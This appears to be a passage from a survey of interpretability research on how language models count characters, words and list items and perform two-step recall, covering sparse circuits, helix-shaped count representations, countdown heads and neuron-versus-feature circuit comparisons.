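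*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports small circuits of neurons in another sparse model, trained on children's stories. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. The researchers extracted circuits for 15 further examples. In 14 of them, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability of the right token, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

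### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes sparse models with 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Even these have only about 42 million nonzero weights at the highest sparsity, 90%.

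OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and back. Part of the training objective was to keep predictions close to the dense model's when the early layers of either model were run first and a bridge converted their output for the later layers of the other.

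They tested the bridges on two tasks, using four-layer models. They first calculated how a sparse-model channel that represents the type of quotation mark would change if a double quote became a single one. When they applied this change to the dense model through the bridge, its probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon also worked, but less strongly. These experiments show that the dense model uses the directions the bridges found, but not that it has the same circuit.

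*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how to make an existing model's attention sparse through further training. In GPT-2, the new circuits overlapped with the original ones by about 40–50%, so the training reorganised the computation as well as removing connections that mattered little.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's weights and approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$. Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads a few channels and writes to a few others. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, then adjusted the nonzero values with a little more training. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse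 from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, while training the other model from the start used 2.9 billion.

The circuits found in the factorised GPT-2 and in the model trained to be sparse were about equally compact for greater-than and for choosing a pronoun. For the indirect-object task and for completing documentation in code, removing the factorised GPT-2's circuits reduced performance, while removing the sparse model's circuits barely reduced it or even improved it. But only about 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, a far smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. They replaced a single matrix and again found circuits with fewer connections than those from a transcoder.

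## Counting towards a limit: line breaks and sentence lengths

Predicting where a line of text will end takes much finer counting than OpenAI's bracket counter needed, since it only had to tell one open bracket from two. Emails, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model trained on them has to predict each line break as well as each word. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

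Two prompts about engineers choosing a chemical element have lines of at most 50 characters. In one, the unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". In the other, the atomic number is 50 and the next word should be "tin". Both unfinished lines have 42 characters. Adding a space and "tin" would make 46, which fits, and the model writes "tin". Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, and the model starts a new line first.

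The prompt doesn't state the limit, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit is from 49 to 52 characters. That leaves a small chance that "aluminum" would fit, and the model gives the line break a probability of 0.79. The model also doesn't see characters, because its input is a list of tokens with no lengths attached.

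Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching the model, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width. They then used a dictionary of 10 million learned features to find quantities that the model does keep separate, including the number of characters in the line so far, the line width and the number of characters remaining. Dozens of features activated on similar passages, and all seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on prose re-wrapped at known widths, from 15 to 150 characters.

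### Adding up the lengths of tokens

A token's embedding contains information about its length in characters, and heads in the first two layers add up these lengths. A head that spreads its attention evenly is poorly suited to adding because it computes an average. In the bracket counter, long lists diluted this average.

Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealised head that avoids dilution by using the last line break as a place to put spare attention. Each token since the line break gets a fixed share $\alpha$. The line break gets whatever is left and contributes nothing to the output. If token $i$ has $\ell_i$ characters and the head writes along a direction $v$, its output after $j$ tokens is

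$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{j}\alpha\,\ell_i\,v=\alpha\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ell_i\Big)v.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, a line of 42 characters gives $2.1\,v$, however long the document is. But the shares add up to 1 after 20 tokens, so a model needs several heads to handle longer lines.

The real heads are cruder. One head in the first layer attends only to the line break for roughly the first four tokens of a line, and writes along directions that stand for counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, it writes an estimate of about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

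Other heads switch over at different points in the line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

### The count lies on a curve

A linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to read a number from the residual stream, recovers the character count early in the model with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The model could be storing the count in the simplest way, along a single direction with a longer vector for a higher count. But a linear probe can succeed even when the count also changes the stream in other directions.

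The researchers looked for those directions by averaging the stream over all tokens with the same count. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them, and in the first three the curve resembles a helix. Ten learned features cover the curve in overlapping stretches that get wider at higher counts. One of the features active at "called", for instance, covers counts of roughly 35 to 55.

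Placing the counts along a straight line would require either very long vectors for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Normalisation would make this worse, since it removes differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths while keeping neighbouring counts apart. The count is still approximate, and probes trained to choose among the 150 values were typically off by about five characters.

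Two experiments suggest that the model uses this curve. In the first, the researchers removed the dimensions that contain it at one early layer, which had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they used the aluminum prompt and edited the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for a different count. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

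### Comparing the count with the line width

At each line break, the model stores the width of the line that just ended, on a curve similar to the one for the count. Heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare this width with the count.

A simplified version shows why a curve is useful for this. Suppose the stream represents a number $n$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos\omega n, \sin\omega n)$. Rotation is a linear operation, so a head's query matrix can rotate the point for the current count $i$ by a fixed angle $\omega\delta$. Its dot product with the key for a line width $k$ is then

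$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k-i-\delta)\big).$$

The score is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers were represented along a straight line, the score would be proportional to $i\times k$, so it would keep growing with either number, without a peak where they match.

A single circle gives only a coarse comparison. If its period is 150 characters, a mismatch of 10 characters lowers the score only from 1 to 0.91. Averaging over three circles, with periods of 150, 75 and 50 characters, lowers it to 0.63. However, the score then no longer falls steadily as the mismatch grows. It drops to −0.44 at a mismatch of 30 and rises back to about 0 at 50. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples, which they call ringing, in Claude. They show that ringing is a natural result of fitting many distinguishable points into a few dimensions.

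In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the last line break when the current line is nearly full.

A single boundary head can't clearly distinguish some distances. For example, one head writes nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, so their outputs change most over different ranges. The sum of their outputs follows a curve in two dimensions on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. When the researchers removed these two dimensions, the loss again rose mainly at line breaks. Changing the model's representation of the number of remaining characters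 changed whether it broke the line before "aluminum".

### Weighing the next word

After "called", eight characters remain on the line. With the space before it, "tin" needs four and "aluminum" needs nine. About a third of the way through the model, features respond to the remaining space regardless of the next word. Later features combine the remaining space with the next word.

In the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature activates when the next word would overrun the line. Its largest inputs come from a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that represents the approaching end of the line. The overrun feature raises the logit of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features lower the logit of the line break when the next word just fits.

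Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular parts of the stream. If we ignore the slight curvature, we can write the vector for $i$ remaining characters and a next token of length $j$ as $x=i\,r+j\,w$, where $r$ and $w$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

$$(w-r)\cdot x=j-i,$$

which is positive exactly when the token is too long. A single dot product is therefore enough to make the decision. Using a boundary of this kind, the researchers could separate real line breaks from other positions fairly well. A randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

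The researchers did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. They also did not work out how it handles words made of several tokens, or cases where words of different lengths are about equally likely.

### Visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a way to mislead the model. They noticed that on other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" instead of the previous line break. In a git diff, a format that lists changes to computer code, these characters mark the start of a section, so it can make sense to count from them.

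When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs reduced the probability of the line break only moderately, and it usually remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the prediction more.

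The researchers call these cases visual illusions, after drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. They are useful evidence because the account of the circuit predicted an error on text unlike the prompts used to find the circuit.

### Heads do most of the counting

Attention heads affected the representation of the character count about four times as much as the MLP blocks did, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of their explanation. Heads both move the information and do most of the computing here, unlike in the year-comparison and addition circuits.

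The counting heads' attention patterns change along the line, so their output is not limited to a linear function of their input. Each counting head in the first layer writes along nearly one direction, like a neuron with a fixed write vector, and the amount it writes depends on the position in the line. Several heads that switch at different positions add up to a curve, much as neurons with different cut-offs add up to greater-than in GPT-2. The boundary heads also use attention to make their comparison, like the second head in the bracket counter.

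So neurons and heads may share the work over the whole behaviour, but it is too strong to claim that they share it at every step. At a ratio of four to one, the neurons still contribute to the count, and the ratio does not cover the later steps. The researchers described those steps with learned features, so we don't know which neurons combine the remaining space with the length of the next word.

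### Sentences of a set length

A similar mechanism helps Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write sentences of a requested length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For requested lengths below 11 words, the model was almost always exactly right. For 24 words, its median error was still under four words.

To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers patched activations between prompts that asked for different lengths. Suppose one prompt asks for 12 words and another for 8, and the model's two sentences start with the same seven words. The researchers stop the 12-word sentence after the seventh word and replace the activation at one token of the instruction with its value from the 8-word prompt. If the logit of "telescope", which would end the sentence at eight words, rises sharply, the replaced activation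 was enough to make the model end the sentence early.

This worked at "-word", the token just after the number, from about layer 4 to layer 18, and had almost no effect after that. The target length therefore reaches "-word" at around layer 4, and later tokens read it from there by layer 18.

Dunefsky and colleagues then measured how much each head in layer 18 wrote to later tokens by attending to "-word". Only three wrote a noticeable amount. Head 28's output peaked fairly early in the sentence, head 24 became active around the middle, and head 30's output peaked at the end. Their combined output grew steadily as the sentence approached its target length, whatever that length was, so the researchers call them countdown heads. Because the patching tested the token these heads read from and not the heads themselves, it is still unclear how much the model's accuracy depends on them.

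### Lengths that the prompt doesn't state

The same heads also appear to count towards lengths that the model has to infer. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts containing several random strings of equal length, using either DNA sequences or base64, which encodes computer data as letters and digits. After two strings of the same length, the model predicts that a third will end at about that length too.

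The researchers used the base64 prompts to test whether the model stores this length at the mark that closes each string. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the first two closing marks with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when it had read the shorter strings.

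The three countdown heads share one set of keys, so the researchers could use those keys to compare how the model stores lengths in different tasks. They matched each length in one task to the length in another task with the most similar key. The matched lengths fell close to a straight line, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. The model therefore represents a requested number of words, a number of base64 characters and the length of a DNA sequence in much the same way, apart from a conversion rate between their units.

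The geometry also matches what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. The keys for target lengths lie on one curve and the queries for current positions on another, and the curves line up so that each position matches the target length equal to it. In head 28 the curves are offset, so early positions match longer targets, which fits the head's activity early in the sentence. The similarities between keys and queries also show the same ringing as in Claude. Two companies trained these models separately, so language models may commonly learn this arrangement.

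To look for other uses, the researchers built probes from the output of the heads' layer near the end of a sentence and ran them on ordinary documents and chats. The probes responded near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, of cells in text tables and of SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters. They also responded in haiku. The researchers picked the most interesting examples by hand, and these show only that the activations were similar to those near the end of a sentence. For the base64 strings, by contrast, patching showed that the stored length affects the prediction.

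### Replications in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other groups have looked for the character count in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of up to 150 characters. They measured how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one was due, and how well a linear probe could recover the character count. Each count has an average vector, and the last column of the table gives the share of the variation among these vectors that three dimensions capture.

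| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Captured by three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (accuracy for four sizes) | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8%, so size alone does not explain the differences between models. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the amount of wrapped text in a model's training data matters more.

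The models that did well usually had a helix like Claude's in the first three dimensions, but the next three were less consistent. The count was easiest to read somewhat later than in Claude, usually in layers 3 to 6. A readable count did not guarantee that a model predicted line breaks well. The probe read the count about equally well in the two Pythia models, but the smaller one predicted just over half as many line breaks.

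Probes can't show whether a model uses the count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by removing the three dimensions that contain the helix at layer 5. The model's line breaks became much less accurate at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

They then tried to improve the model by making its helix more regular. On text wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters, the original model's first predicted line break missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. The researchers trained a small set of added weights to move the layer-5 activations towards an ideal helix, without training the model on the correct line breaks. This reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

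A further test complicates this apparently strong support for the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Ordinary training had also cut the error by about two-thirds while making the helix only slightly more regular. The model needs the helix, but an irregular helix does not seem to be the main cause of its errors. Both kinds of training must have improved something else, and the researchers could recover much of the gain by copying activations from later layers.

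In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B on four other tasks: bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of a number. Clear curves appeared when the model could get the value from the current token alone. When it had to combine information from several positions or work out what the text meant, the representation had more dimensions or no clear shape. Claude's character count is an exception, since it depends on every token in the line and still forms a clear curve.

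The results on attention heads also varied by model. For indentation, heads in Qwen3 4B shifted the curve 4 to 10 times as strongly as heads in the Gemma models. Patching showed that the relevant dimensions carried information about the task in every case, including those without a clear curve. So the evidence that models store such quantities in a few dimensions is broader than the evidence for Claude's particular geometry.

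### A count that does not reach the answer

Some open models give wrong answers to simple counting questions even though a probe can recover the right count from their activations. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

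In Llama 3.2 1B, a linear probe predicted the true count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding. But each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have relied on prompt length instead. The test also used only 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 words.

Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer came from. In Llama 3.2 1B, the MLP block in layer 14 changed the top-ranked number from 12 to 8. In the 3B model, the MLP block in layer 26 changed it from 10 to 14. According to Venkatesh, these late blocks overwrite a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

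The ablations support this better in the larger model. Zeroing the block in Llama 3.2 1B never corrected an answer. It left the answer at 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and changed it from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average on lists of different words. The model then answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 apples, and gave an answer one too high for 10 and 12.

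Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words also corrected the 3B model's answer for ten apples, but not the 1B model's. With these separators, the layer-26 block favoured the right answer over 14. The error therefore seems to depend on the block's response to a row of repeated words.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven larger models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. The models' mistakes differed more than we would expect if they all simply lost track of long lists. Qwen2.5 32B was right on every list of 10 common words but only 5% of lists of 11, for which it often answered 12. When Llama 3.1 70B miscounted common words, its answer was too low 99% of the time.

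Splitting items into more tokens did not make counting harder either. Every model did better on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the longest lists of random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. The strings may have been easier to count because they were more distinctive.

When a model answered incorrectly, a probe still recovered the true count 85–96% of the time, compared with 11–26% for always guessing the most common true count. But a probe trained on lists of up to 10 items predicted about 10 for all longer lists. If the counts lie on a curve, this is unsurprising, because a straight line fitted to one part of a curve may not fit the rest. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model's unembedding can use the same direction.

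Ait Hou and colleagues tried to fix the errors by multiplying the output of a late MLP block by −0.5. This corrected 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B model. It is not a useful repair, though, because in the 32B model it fixed 84 answers and spoiled 182. In Gemma 2 27B, which also tended to replace odd counts with even ones, it corrected only 5.5% of the errors. Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so an explanation found in one needs testing in the other.

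### Counting with written reasoning

Ait Hou and colleagues got much better results by telling three of the models to list the items before giving the total, which raised their accuracy to between 97% and 100%.

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied why writing out steps helps models. They scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked 12 groups of models, with and without written reasoning, how many records there were. Without reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Over the full range of lengths and counts, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

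They examined Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B in more detail. When the models answer directly, certain heads at the final token attend to all the records at once and combine information from them. Ablating these heads changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4% and 6% for random heads in the same layers. This information is noisy. A simple classifier given Qwen's activation at the end of a record could identify whether the record was the first, second or a later one only 46% of the time.

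When the models reason in writing, they list the records one at a time. Before each new item, other heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage. Ablating these heads increased the rate of failing to write the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 points for random heads. The running count was also much clearer, and the classifier identified an item's number in Qwen's reasoning 98% of the time.

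To test whether the models use this running count, Shan and colleagues took lists without written numbers and replaced the activations at one item with those from a later item, such as the third item's with the fourth's. If the model keeps its place through these activations, it should then skip the fourth record and write the fifth. Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers patched in the third item's own activations instead, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma skipped one in two trials.

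After most successful skips, the model continued with the following record without further patching. But the patched activations also contain the record's content, so the model may have used that content rather than a number to continue. The researchers have not yet identified the heads or neurons that update the count after each item.

Once the list is complete, the models take the total from it. Zeroing the activations for the records in the original passage left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Zeroing the activations for the written list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

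Written reasoning replaces one difficult count with many simpler retrievals, but each retrieval can fail. If a model misses the next record 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will list all 20 records correctly in about two-thirds of cases ($0.98^{20}\approx0.67$). Longer passages make each retrieval harder. With 5 records and written reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B was right in 100% of trials when the passage was 1,000 tokens long, but in only 43.3% when it was 20,000 tokens long.

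## Two-step recall: the capital of the state containing Dallas

A language model may take an intermediate step without writing it down. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good model gives "Austin" as its next token. It may recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it may have learned that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital", without using Texas at all. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which happened.

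### Tracing the answer with learned features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second model whose 30 million learned features stand in for the neurons in Claude's MLP blocks. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), describes the method. They calculated how the features affected one another and the answer on this prompt, then grouped similar features by hand.

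The resulting graph has two branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that the researchers called "say a capital", which promote the names of capitals in general. The two branches meet at features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found signs of the shortcut, so Claude seems to use both routes.

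The researchers tested the graph by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that were not capitals. On Neuronpedia, a website where users can build and test such graphs, interrupting the "capital" step produced the answer "Texas".

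The best evidence for the Texas step comes from replacing it with California. The researchers recorded which features stood for California on a prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have changed the answer.

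During an intervention, the researchers held features in earlier layers at chosen values, so the effects in those layers had to match the graph's predictions. They therefore gave the most weight to changes in Claude's answer. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same question in neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the model's own neurons. They wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and started the model's reply with "Answer:". They used RelP, which holds attention patterns fixed, to score every neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits for each question. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum, except 12 that appeared in their circuits regardless of the task.

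This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Each neuron had automatically generated descriptions from an earlier project. Positive and negative activations had separate descriptions because a gated neuron can have either. The researchers picked 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Notes on individual neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
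|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | One responds mainly to Houston, the other to various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | One is specific to English, one is multilingual and one concerns statehood | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | One is specific to English, one is multilingual and one concerns Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | All four descriptions include the word "capital" | Yes |
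| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | One responds to words ending in "un" | Yes |

To steer a group, the researchers multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Multiplying by 0 removes the group's contribution, and multiplying by −4 reverses it and makes it four times as strong. Steering changed the top answer for five groups, and each change fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states.

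Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. One possible reason is that the question hardly depends on the word "state", since "capital" and "Dallas" already suggest Austin. Another is that some of the 234 neurons left out of the groups supply the same information. Steering all the neurons related to "state" in the larger circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

The six groups match the categories Anthropic found in a different model with different units. The match is less surprising because the researchers already knew those categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. They also had some freedom in choosing each group's steering strength, and a large negative multiple can push a neuron to a value it would never normally take. The experiments show that these neurons can change the answer, but not how much each group normally contributes to it.

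### One neuron that favours capitals over states

A narrower experiment changed only one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079), which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. On most of the questions, this change switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

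The neuron always writes along the same vector, so it can't select Austin for one question and Sacramento for another. It probably promotes capitals over state names, while other parts of the model determine which capital. Its automatic description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals, which suggests when the neuron fires but not how it affects the choice between a capital and a state.

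Huang and colleagues had found no task on which changing one neuron changed GPT-2 XL's behaviour. L23/N8079 shows that a single neuron can sometimes be that important in a larger model. But changing it did not switch the answer on every question, so the model must sometimes have other ways to favour the capital.

### The comparison on subject-verb agreement

The Dallas circuit illustrates that neurons make good nodes, but the stronger evidence comes from subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues measured how many units a circuit needs for that task, using four kinds of sentence from an existing benchmark.

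| Prompt | Next word | Changed subject | Next word after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | athletes | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | secretary | has |

For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to score the units in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, replaced the rest with their averages, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

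Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the MLP blocks' output coordinates, and the scores may explain why. A few activations had very high scores and accounted for much of the effect. The highest-scoring activations were also spread through the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

The researchers then compared neurons with features from a public set of sparse autoencoders for the same model. When they scored the units with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of features. RelP removed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Part of the features' apparent advantage had therefore come from how researchers scored the units.

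Activations still gave smaller circuits than output coordinates when the researchers scored units using the original sentences without the changed versions. This matters because most real behaviours lack matched pairs of prompts. The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where circuits of activations came close to those of learned features.

The neurons are also somewhat interpretable individually. In a 500-neuron circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers, and several respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in English and Russian. At "cars", the important neurons are mostly in the last few layers and respond to pronouns or verb forms. This is consistent with attention heads carrying the subject's number to the last position, where neurons determine the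 verb form.

The connections are harder to simplify. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers had up to 500,000 possible edges per sentence. They needed about 100,000 of these for a faithfulness above 80%. A graph that size is too large for a person to read, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

### The case for learned features

The benchmark comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which used it to argue for learned features. In Pythia 70M, 100 nodes in a circuit of learned features explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding numbers were 500 and 50,000. Eliminating the behaviour required removing a few features, compared with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Hired raters also found the features in Pythia significantly easier to interpret than the neurons.

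Arora and colleagues respond that this comparison used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of the model's internal vectors as a neuron, even if no nonlinearity had acted on it. Their circuits could also include error nodes, which restore whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. An error node can contain an entire vector, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that counting it as one node is unfair to neurons. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse.

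Arora and colleagues also counted an error term as a single node, so their comparison did not disadvantage learned features in this respect. Neurons need no error nodes, and researchers can find them without training a second model. Researchers could also trace the same neurons at different stages of training, while learned features would usually need retraining.

This reply deals with the size of a circuit better than with how easy the circuit is to understand. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for circuits of learned features, give two reasons why neurons are hard to read. A neuron may respond to many unrelated concepts, and its activation is rarely exactly zero, so it is hard to tell when it is active. Ranking neurons by their effect avoids having to decide which are active, since a neuron with a small activation and no effect on the answer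 gets a low score, but a neuron with a high score may still respond to many unrelated concepts.

In the agreement circuit, a neuron in layer 19 has the description "direct references to objects or concepts" for its negative activations. When Arora and colleagues read the texts themselves, they found that it responds to plural subjects such as "they". Its positive activations were less clear and seemed to involve plural forms of a verb in Spanish and Portuguese. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and propose grouping neurons and describing the groups automatically.

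### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Arora and colleagues built a system called ADAG to do this. It starts from the neurons in a set of traced circuits and gives each neuron two profiles on every prompt. The input profile estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to the logit $z_v$ of each leading candidate $v$ for the next token:

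$$a\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation.

ADAG then measures how similar two neurons are. Let $p$ be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and $q$ that of their output profiles, with negative values replaced by zero. Their similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean

$$S=\frac{2pq}{p+q},$$

or zero if either value is zero. ADAG averages this over the prompts where both neurons are in the circuit and uses the result to sort the neurons into clusters. The researchers choose the number of clusters.

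The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose two neurons respond to the same tokens (input similarity 0.9), but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it (output similarity −0.5). An ordinary mean would give 0.2, but the harmonic mean gives 0. Clustering these neurons together would be a mistake, because their effects would partly cancel when someone steered the cluster.

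When ADAG grouped neurons into 64 clusters for the capitals questions, almost no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. Standard clustering methods put such pairs together 10% to 23% of the time. But ADAG's clusters were not sharply separated. They had a silhouette score of 0.19 out of a maximum of 1. The score measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to others.

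ADAG describes each cluster's input and output separately and scores the descriptions by simulation, as Bills and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL. For the input, one model is given the prompts with the most influential tokens highlighted and writes a description, and another predicts each token's influence from that description. For the output, the models use the candidate next tokens and how strongly the cluster promotes or suppresses each one.

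The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups of neurons that people had put together for the Dallas circuit. The expert worked from the same information that the language models received, and the same automatic procedure scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Input, human | Input, ADAG | Output, human | Output, ADAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
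| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
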